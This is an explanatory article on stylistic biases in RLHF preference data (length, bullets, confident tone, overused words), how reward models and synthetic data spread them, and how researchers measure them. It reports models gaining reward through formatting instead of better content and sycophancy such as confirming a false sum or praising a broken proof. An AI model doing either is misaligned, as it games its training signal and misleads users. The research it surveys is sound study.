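# Stylistic biases in human preference data and how synthetic training data spreads them

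## How pairwise ratings train a language model

Developers train chatbots partly on pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A collection of these comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, is preference data. Training on it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the answers (raters, or labelers) respond to content and also to stylistic traits, such as length, lists, bold text, word choice or tone, which can change while the content stays the same. A stylistic bias is a preference for a stylistic trait beyond what the trait adds to the answer's quality for its reader. Training turns raters' choices into a score and then pushes a model toward high scores, so a bias in the ratings can end up in the model's own writing. Developers now also train models on model-written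 text, which can spread the bias to other models.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One answer is a single sentence: "Blot the stain with a clean cloth without rubbing, cover it with salt for ten minutes, rinse it in cold water, and then wash the shirt as usual." Another has the same four instructions in this form:

> Removing a red wine stain from a cotton shirt takes just a few simple steps:
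>
> - **Blot the stain:** Press a clean cloth on the stain, without rubbing.
> - **Apply salt:** Cover the stain with salt and leave it for ten minutes.
> - **Rinse the shirt:** Rinse the stain in cold water.
> - **Wash as usual:** Then wash the shirt as you normally would.
>
> By following these steps, you can remove the red wine stain from your shirt.

The bulleted answer is more than twice as long and no more help with the shirt, but a rater still chooses it. Real pairs can look similar. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one in which the prompt asks for five countries that start with S. One model wrote five names separated by commas, another wrote an introductory sentence and a numbered list, and GPT-4, acting as the judge in place of a person, preferred the numbered list.

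### What a click records

Pairwise rating comes partway through a longer training process. A base model has learned only to continue text, much of it from the web. To turn it into an instruct model, one that answers users, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version, which OpenAI used to make its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set covering some 13,000 prompts. SFT gives a model a style before anyone has compared answers. If the contractors like short paragraphs, for example, the model learns to write them.

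Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so ranking is an efficient way to collect many comparisons. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Most of what a rater thinks about a pair of answers never reaches the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces on which raters mark how much better one answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to which answer the rater preferred before training the reward model. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. In the shirt example, the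 record consists of the prompt, the bulleted answer marked as chosen and the plain one marked as rejected. The record would be the same whether the rater found the bullets easier to follow or took the extra length for thoroughness.

### From clicks to a score

A reward model turns these records into a score for any single answer. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs out of the fine-tuned language model: they removed its final layer, which would otherwise produce the next word, and trained it to output one number for a prompt and an answer together. The link between that number and the clicks is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula much older than language models:

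P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward difference of 0.5 means a 62% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every reward would alter no prediction. (OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.)

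Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons, which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. If 100 people saw the two stain answers and 62 chose the bulleted one, the best-fitting difference in reward would be about 0.5. With an even split, it would be zero. If all 100 chose the bulleted answer, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew. In practice, almost no pair gets 100 raters, but the reward model is fitted to thousands of pairs at once, and many of them include bullets. It can therefore learn to score bulleted answers higher in general, even on prompts no rater has seen.

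In the stain example, the 0.5 is the combined effect of length, bullets and bold text. Measuring the effect of the bullets alone requires a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one trait. The difference in reward between the two versions is the reward gap for that trait, written δ.

A reward model seems to average out the quirks of individual raters to some degree. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out labelers 69.6% of the time, so most of what the scores capture is taste that the labelers share. That shared taste can include a fondness for lists as well as good judgment.

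### Pushing the model toward the score

In the next stage the model under training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This needs no further human labels. Left to itself, the policy would drift toward strange text that happens to score well, in regions where the reward model has seen no comparisons and its scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The quantity to maximize is

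average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β is the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the further the policy will go for the sake of reward. (Ouyang and colleagues use the letter the other way round, for the weight of the penalty itself, as do most papers on the subject.) The sum treats half a point for bullets exactly like half a point for a better remedy. As Zhang and colleagues argue, bullets are usually the easier half point to get, since a model can change its formatting more readily than it can improve its content.

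Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without changing the policy. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. If only one of sixteen drafts about the stain has bullets, that draft starts half a point ahead. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning drafts, which trains it to write answers like the ones the reward model selects.

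Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any given reward, one can write down the policy that maximizes the penalized objective above. They then solved that relation for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer comes out as

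(1/β) × log(policy's probability of the answer ÷ starting model's probability of the answer)

The Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels. This leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from the preference data and the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Every training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is bigger when the policy still has the pair in the wrong order. The two stain answers contain the same instructions, so a DPO step on them mostly trains the model on differences in layout and padding.

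Later variants of DPO often reintroduce a reward model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had the policy generate five answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

Companies usually repeat this sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes developers continually updating the preference data and the reward models. From the second round on, raters may be comparing answers from a model already shaped by earlier ratings. If both answers use bullets, a rater who dislikes bullets cannot record that preference.

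### How model output gets back into training

Human raters supply only part of what current models learn from. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Human preference data are expensive, and many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Synthetic data are training text or preference labels that a model has produced, and they can enter training in three ways.

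Synthetic data spreads a style most directly when it is used as example answers. A developer has one model, the teacher, answer many prompts, then trains another model, the student, on those answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student learns to reproduce the teacher's text, including its bullet points, even if no rater or reward model favours them.

Model output also enters as preference data, where it can supply the candidate answers, the labels, or both. Models have supplied candidates from the beginning, when InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers from descendants of GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues examined several preference datasets, including one from the website Chatbot Arena with 55,000 conversations in which members of the public chose between answers from more than 70 models. Another, UltraFeedback, has four models' answers to each of 64,000 prompts, all labeled by GPT-4.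 Human taste shapes the Arena labels directly, but it can influence UltraFeedback's labels only through what GPT-4 absorbed in training. Labels can also be based on correctness instead of taste. In mathematics, as Lambert notes, a developer can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, although the correct answers may still happen to share stylistic features.

The remaining way chatbot text enters training data is through the web. People post chatbot answers on forums and paste them into articles, and developers collect web pages to train the next base model. The bulleted advice about the shirt can be on one of those billions of pages, with nothing to show that a chatbot wrote it, and affect the base model before SFT or any rating.

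### When a preference for style is a bias

Whether the rater's choice of the bulleted stain answer was biased depends on whether the bullets help the reader. Someone treating a stain at the sink may well find the next step faster in a list than in the middle of a sentence. A preference for longer answers is even harder for an outsider to judge. An answer is often longer because it contains more, such as a warning to keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain has gone, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is responding to content.

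For example, suppose people with an actual stain, having tried both versions, would choose the bulleted one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward difference of 0.2. If raters choose it 62% of the time, the difference is 0.5, and the stylistic bias is the extra 0.3 rather than the full 0.5. The 62% is much easier to collect than the 55%, so a study can show that raters like a trait without establishing whether they like it too much.

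The person rating a response is rarely the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers had not written the users' prompts and could misjudge what a user wanted. Zhang and colleagues note that in RLHF generally, a small group of labelers stands in for everyone who will use the model. They add that even a real human preference for certain formats can cause problems in training, because a policy that learns from its own scored answers can greatly overuse those formats.

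Style and content are hardest to separate in matters of tone. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that answers 5 is agreeing with a false claim, while a model that says "You are fantastic" is flattering the user. The flattery here is a stylistic trait because deleting it leaves the arithmetic unchanged, whereas correcting the arithmetic changes the content. A model can flatter the user and still give the right answer, or confirm the wrong one in a dry tone.

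Researchers often measure both under the single word "sycophancy", partly because the word is used loosely. Lambert defines it as over-agreeing with users' beliefs or flattering them. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) are mostly about flattery, but the scale's preliminary list of nine facets includes agreement as well as obsequiousness and uncritical evaluation. A better reason to measure the two together is that praising someone's work also means judging it, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise is about what users have produced, not the users themselves. A model that calls a broken proof elegant both flatters and misinforms its author, and no edit could remove the flattery without changing the content.

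A combined measure gives different behaviours the same number. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that a single score shows how much a model agrees with users but not why, and that ordinary politeness, which is often good for people, can be mistaken for sycophancy. This makes style harder to study, because a rater who picks the sycophantic answer may have enjoyed the compliment or may have believed that 18 − 12 is 5, and only the first is a preference about style.

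## Stylistic traits that human raters reward

A pairwise comparison records which answer a rater chose but not why. To isolate the effect of style, researchers have constructed answers that differ, as far as possible, only in one chosen trait and asked people to judge them. They have tested word choice, confidence, length and grammar this way. The evidence that raters also favour familiar-sounding text comes from existing human ratings.

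### Word choice

Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". Juzek and Ward found in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) that "delves" rose from 0.2 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.4 in 2024 in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They identified 21 words that had become more common in abstracts for no evident reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. To test whether raters like these words, they had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each of 30 abstracts, one with at least three of the words and one with none, and recruited 201 people in India to choose between them.

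After exclusions, Juzek and Ward had only 607 ratings of these pairs. Overall, raters slightly favoured the versions without the words, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). In half of the pairs, however, the first sentence of one version contained "delve", and raters chose the other version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspected that some raters had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. They also faulted their own method, because forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit the content makes the abstract worse.

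Juzek and Ward described a larger experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), this time without prescribing the model's words. To list words that training on human preferences might have encouraged, they first compared two versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. The adjective "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

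The largest percentages are unreliable, since 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words is about one occurrence. The list also includes words that are there by chance, such as "radar". Still, it contains 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots. The comparison cannot show that ratings caused the differences in word use, because Llama Instruct differs from Llama Base in supervised fine-tuning as well as in preference training.

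To build the pairs, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce each of 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct used the keywords to write 500 new versions of about 100 words. They threw out any version with one of the 21 words from their earlier study. They scored each remaining version by adding up, for all its words, how much more often the instruct model uses the word than the base model does. For each abstract they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions, and they kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 105 words and the low-scoring ones 104. Because the model wrote each version separately, the sentences differ in other ways too, so these are not strict counterfactual pairs. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no other consistent difference.

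Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 ratings. The raters preferred the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that to a reward difference of about 0.1, a fifth of the difference in the stain example. They argue that training can turn such a slight preference into a noticeable habit.

The result is also less certain than Juzek and Ward's p-value (p < 0.01) suggests, because their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from 213 people who judged about 19 pairs each. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gave the same 52.4%, with a z-score of 33. But that z-score compares 52.4% with zero, whereas raters with no preference would choose the word-rich version 50% of the time. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points,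 so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 55%, which includes an even split.

"Nuanced" has the highest weight of any word in the score, so the pairs that contained it had by far the largest score differences and should have produced the strongest preference for the word-rich version. Instead, raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have stood out to raters. If so, raters hired before ChatGPT became famous may have rewarded words that raters now mark down.

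Juzek and Ward discarded 187 of their 400 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 had failed attention checks, 18 had answered too fast to have read the abstracts properly, and 11 had finished fewer than ten items. This rate is normal for online research, and removing random clicks makes a real preference easier to detect. But commercial raters may be more like the participants who failed the checks than those who passed. The preference in real training data is weaker than 52.4% if hurried raters click at random, but stronger if they skim for impressive words.

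The choice of countries raises a similar problem. AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so these participants probably resembled the people who train chatbots more than Americans would have. Without a comparison group, though, the experiment cannot show whether living in Kenya or the Philippines affected their choices. The participants also earned about $15 an hour, while commercial raters often work under stress for little money, conditions that Juzek and Ward could not ethically reproduce.

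### Confident wording

Confidence has a much larger effect, and it does more harm because confident wording hides mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions. A hidden instruction told the model to respond authoritatively, as if it knew the topic well, in some cases, and to be cautious and uncertain in others. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves to estimate how many errors the responses actually contained.

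| Instruction to the model | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% of answers |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while crowd workers found the fewest there. The crowd workers' error rate was more than half the researchers' for cautious answers but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones.

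The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer mistakes. The cautious instruction also made models refuse far more often, and the figures exclude those refusals. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own error marks are not strictly unbiased. Even so, differences in content alone would not explain why the crowd marked errors less often as the researchers marked them more often.

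Difficult vocabulary did not make crowdworkers more likely to miss factual errors. They marked errors in 4.4% of answers when the instruction asked for long words and technical terms, and in 5.1% when it asked for language fit for a child. The researchers marked errors in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively, so the crowdworkers missed most errors in both kinds of answer.

Raters can miss an error without preferring the answer that contains it. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this could be because good answers sound sure of themselves. The effects of the hidden instructions are better evidence of a preference for assertiveness. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest ratings of all.

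### Length and grammar against facts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had raters weigh style against accuracy. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each of 40 general-knowledge questions. Some were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were accurate but had spelling mistakes or broken grammar. Each kind of answer had one version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions.

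Wu and Aji then had 377 American crowdworkers compare all the versions in pairs, in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom they call experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The results are Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. An answer rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

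| Answer | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating from the crowd by 121 points, while several major factual errors lowered it by only 66. A long answer with major errors would therefore beat a short correct one about 58% of the time. The experts disliked short answers about as much as the crowd did, but they rated answers with major errors 270 points lower, so the same long answer would win only about 31% of the time. The crowd also rated answers with broken grammar almost the same as answers with major factual errors, whereas the experts rated the ungrammatical answers more than 200 points higher.

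Preferring the longer of two correct answers is not necessarily a bias. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. Choosing 100 words of bad advice over 50 words of good advice is harder to defend.

The expert figures are rough, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 comparisons. The crowd's ratings are also noisy. Crowdworkers and experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, and careless clicking pulls every rating toward the starting value of 1000. That could explain why errors lowered the crowd's ratings so little, but not why the crowd penalized shortness almost twice as much as major errors, since random clicks would shrink both penalties alike.

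### Familiar text

People tend to like what they have seen before and to believe what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue from such findings in psychology that raters favour conventional text, and they call this typicality bias. To measure how conventional an answer is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. In their model, the reward for an answer is

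true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability of the answer) + noise

where a positive α means that, of two equally useful answers, raters prefer the more predictable one.

HelpSteer is a dataset with separate human ratings for the correctness and helpfulness of each answer. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The strength of this tendency, α, was estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities used to measure predictability, and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another base model did.

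Typicality bias could make chatbots repetitive. With the reward above, the ideal policy raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + αβ, where β is the optimization pressure. For example, if αβ is 1 and the starting model tells one joke twice as often as an equally good one, the trained model will tell it four times as often as the other. *Verbalized Sampling* offers this as one reason why a chatbot that can tell many jokes about coffee keeps telling the same one.

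However, nobody varied the familiarity of the HelpSteer answers, so the more predictable ones may have been better in ways that correctness ratings miss. Improbable text is often defective. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper about language models as judges, cites research in which making a model's word choices more random increased the incoherence of its text more than the novelty. A rater who prefers a coherent answer to a muddled one with the same facts is judging quality, but the regression would count that preference toward α.

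Typicality bias also fits poorly with the experiments on word choice. Juzek and Ward listed "nuanced" and "underscore" because a base model rarely uses them, so raters who prefer text that is probable under a base model should favor these words less. If raters do like them, something other than typicality bias must explain why.

### Why style sways raters

The most common explanation is haste. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters look for certain words because they can spot a word faster than they can judge an argument. Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait at least 20 seconds before responding, but most people need closer to 50 to read two 100-word answers. The experts spent about two minutes on each comparison and noticed far more errors, but they also had more education, so the extra time may not be the reason. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by giving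 some raters more time than others.

Facts are also harder to check than style, but that cannot be the whole explanation. One of Wu and Aji's flawed answers recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, which raters could doubt without looking anything up. The crowdworkers do not seem to have been reading closely. Even when asked to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, they rated short answers with several major errors (955) about as accurate as short correct ones (963).

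In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers' overall quality ratings depended heavily on whether a model had refused to answer and only weakly on factual errors. The difficulty of checking facts explains this better than inattention does. In an earlier round of the study, the researchers slipped in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated them lower over 97% of the time. The researchers also told them to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia. The crowdworkers agreed with one another well about refusals, which anyone can see, but less well about factual errors, which take effort to find.

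Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it less true and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first and then judge its parts to match. A confident tone could work in the same way, by making a good first impression that leads people to mark fewer factual errors.

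Asking raters to mark specific errors before giving an overall rating may not make them better at finding mistakes. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall ratings tracked errors more closely when the same people had marked the errors first. But this would also happen if raters' first impressions influenced which errors they marked.

Some choices may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they did not hold, or formed them on the spot from whatever was salient. In ratings of how harmful prompts are, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concern values, not style, and Ghafouri and colleagues think raters usually have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But neither of two abstracts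 written from the same keywords is clearly better, so a participant who has to pick one may well go by a word that stands out, and might choose differently another day.

Raters may also have different tastes from the people who use chatbots. One popular theory is that "delve" and similar words are more common in the English of countries where raters live, such as Nigeria. Juzek and Ward searched samples of several national varieties of English for their 21 words and found no sign that the words are especially common in any of them, though most of the samples were only about a million words long. They also suggest that age may matter. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so models may have learned the tastes of younger people. Nobody has tested this by giving the same pairs of responses to raters of different ages.

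*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that open with warm, unconditional validation. Raters working under the same conditions could shift in the same direction, in which case averaging their ratings would not remove the shift. For example, if strain affected a fifth of ratings and moved those choices 15 percentage points toward a trait, an even split would become 53% to 47%, a reward difference of about 0.12.

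These numbers are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, with no data from raters, and their evidence on strain comes mostly from content moderators. Their planned pilot would measure the tone of three versions of an open model. It could show that the tone changes during training, but not that tired or distressed raters caused the change. A direct test would need records of what each rater had seen and when, which AI companies keep private.

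### The case that raters simply like clear writing

People may choose well-formatted answers because good formatting helps them. The experiments on confidence, length and wording don't rule this out, since none of them varied bullets, headings or bold text.

The taste for style may not be limited to paid raters. On compar:IA, a website run by the French government, unpaid members of the public put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They had cast more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, expect that longer, more confident and more emoji-filled answers may still have an advantage there. They do not measure this bias, and they consider it difficult to separate from what users genuinely want. Some voters may not read both answers, but they may also skim a chatbot's answers at home, and if most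 users skim, an answer that is easy to skim is better for them.

This argument works best for layout, because raters can tell for themselves whether a list is easier to follow. It doesn't work for confidence, because Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers, and someone who acts on an error is worse off even if they enjoyed reading the answer.

A preference for certain words is not clearly a mistake. Juzek and Ward point out that most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North, while many of the people who rate answers live in the Global South. If a rater in Nairobi likes "underscore" and a reader in London is tired of it, the model has learned a taste that the reader doesn't share.

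## Finding stylistic preferences in comparison data

Experiments on raters are slow, and each one covers only the traits researchers thought to test. But people have also cast hundreds of thousands of votes between ordinary chatbot answers, which naturally vary in length, layout and tone. An analyst can name a few traits and estimate how strongly each one correlates with winning, or use software to search the votes for traits not chosen in advance.

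### Giving length a score of its own

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each model has a single strength, s, in place of a reward for each answer. By the summer of 2024 the ranking had begun to puzzle people. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their users expected. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time checked whether style was the reason. It added four terms to the formula:

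P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one trait: length, headers, bold text or list items. Each γ is a coefficient for how much that difference affects the predicted vote. This is a logistic regression with one row of data per vote. Each row has +1 in the column for model A, −1 in the column for model B, 0 for every other model, and the four style differences in their own columns. The fit estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together, by the same rule that trains a reward model.

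The regression can separate a model's strength from its habit of writing long answers because length varies from prompt to prompt. If A beats B more often on the prompts where A writes more, the coefficient for length goes up. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

For each trait, LMSYS divides the difference between the answers by their total:

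z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the size of z is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33, so the same 20-token difference counts 17 times as much. The two answers about the wine stain have 28 and 74 words, which gives 46/102, or 0.45. The formula is cruder for lists, because when only one answer has bullets, the number of bullets doesn't affect the result. Four bullets against none gives 4/4, or 1, and one bullet or forty against none would also give 1.

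In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis on the same site with emojis and tone added. These are the coefficients from both years:

| Trait | LMSYS, all four traits | LMSYS, formatting only | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

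LMSYS normalized each z before fitting but did not explain how. If it divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, a typical difference in length adds 0.249 to the longer answer's log-odds of winning, which gives it a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model. A typical difference in list items would give the answer with more of them a 51% chance.

Even small coefficients can reorder a ranking when the models' scores are close. With all four traits controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place.

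The middle column of the table may be misleading. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for list items more than tripled, although the votes were the same. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so the list coefficient then included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something else missing from the regression.

To measure tone, Chen and colleagues used a Google model to sort the chatbots' answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Voters slightly favoured warmth, with a coefficient of 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Emojis made practically no difference (−0.004). In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, which Chen and colleagues attributed to users who had asked for insults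 with prompts like "Roast me".

The site is now a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and it routinely uses style control. The code it released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* produces all of its leaderboards and includes the extra terms for style. The style-controlled ranking is the default view for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on an outside site that tracks benchmarks. But in August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched its web search leaderboard to the plain formula by default, because style had different effects there and the company wanted to study them first.

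Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found a similar preference for length on its own chat platform (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). The platform occasionally interrupts a conversation to show a second model's answer beside the current model's, and asks the user to choose one or call a tie. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These raw figures may reflect wordier models being better, but users still favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers in a regression that accounted for each model's strength.

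Controlling for length alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th on Scale's leaderboard and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text without Markdown, the symbols that a chat window turns into headings, bold text and lists. It rose from 9th to 5th when Scale controlled for formatting alone.

About 89% of Scale's users had been to college, and most took part in three comparisons or fewer, during conversations they had started themselves. A preference for longer responses may therefore have sources other than haste and poor education.

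### Searching for traits nobody named

A regression of this kind can only find traits on its list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched without a list. They first turned each answer into an embedding, a series of 1,536 numbers that is similar for similar texts, and then subtracted answer B's embedding from answer A's. With the two stain answers, the shared advice about salt and cold water should largely cancel, leaving mostly the differences in layout and padding.

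People can't interpret the 1,536 differences directly, so Movva and colleagues compressed them with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. They used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for an average pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of the trait and negative when answer B does. When the researchers allowed more features, a larger share of them were redundant.

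At this point a feature is only a number, so GPT-5 read five pairs with high values of the feature and described what set the answers apart, for example "uses Markdown-style formatting: headings, lists, bold". A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and judged which answer fitted the description better. Movva and colleagues kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

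The method uses the votes only in the last step, where a logistic regression for each remaining feature predicts the vote from that feature and the difference in word count. Including word count keeps a trait from scoring well merely because it makes answers longer. Movva and colleagues report the result as a change in win rate. If an answer wins 60% of the time when it has more of a trait than its rival and 40% when it has less, the effect is +20 percentage points.

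Because the early steps ignore the votes, they also show which preferences a dataset could record. Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were told to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 different models and vary in style, tone and whether they refuse the request. Community Alignment's come from one model that was instructed to write four answers with "diverse values", and they differ more in subject matter. A developer who wanted to learn about tone would learn much less from Community Alignment, however carefully its annotators voted.

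Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: these two, Arena, Reddit, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. They removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness may decide those votes and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

Annotators showed some familiar preferences, generally choosing direct answers over evasive ones and structured layouts over paragraphs. Writing prose instead of a list lowered the win rate by 48 points in Community Alignment, while Markdown formatting raised it by 19 points on Arena. Refusing the user's request had the largest effect on Arena, lowering the win rate by 31 points.

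Informality made answers more likely to win in some datasets and less likely in others. Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 traits. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An informal tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis greatly improved an answer's chances on Arena, but in PRISM it reduced them more than any other trait tested.

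Reddit users and PRISM's annotators may differ here because of context rather than taste. The Reddit "votes" are upvotes on comments, and a one-liner can suit a comment thread. PRISM encouraged its annotators to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where the same one-liner might be offensive. But developers often pool preference datasets, and a standard reward model can't represent the disagreement. It may learn the larger dataset's preference, or the opposing votes may partly cancel out.

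Annotators also disagree within a dataset. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists over paragraphs varied from person to person far more than any other preference. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. A single coefficient for lists reflects the majority's preference but is wrong for that 18%. Giving individual annotators their own coefficient for this one trait slightly improved predictions of their votes.

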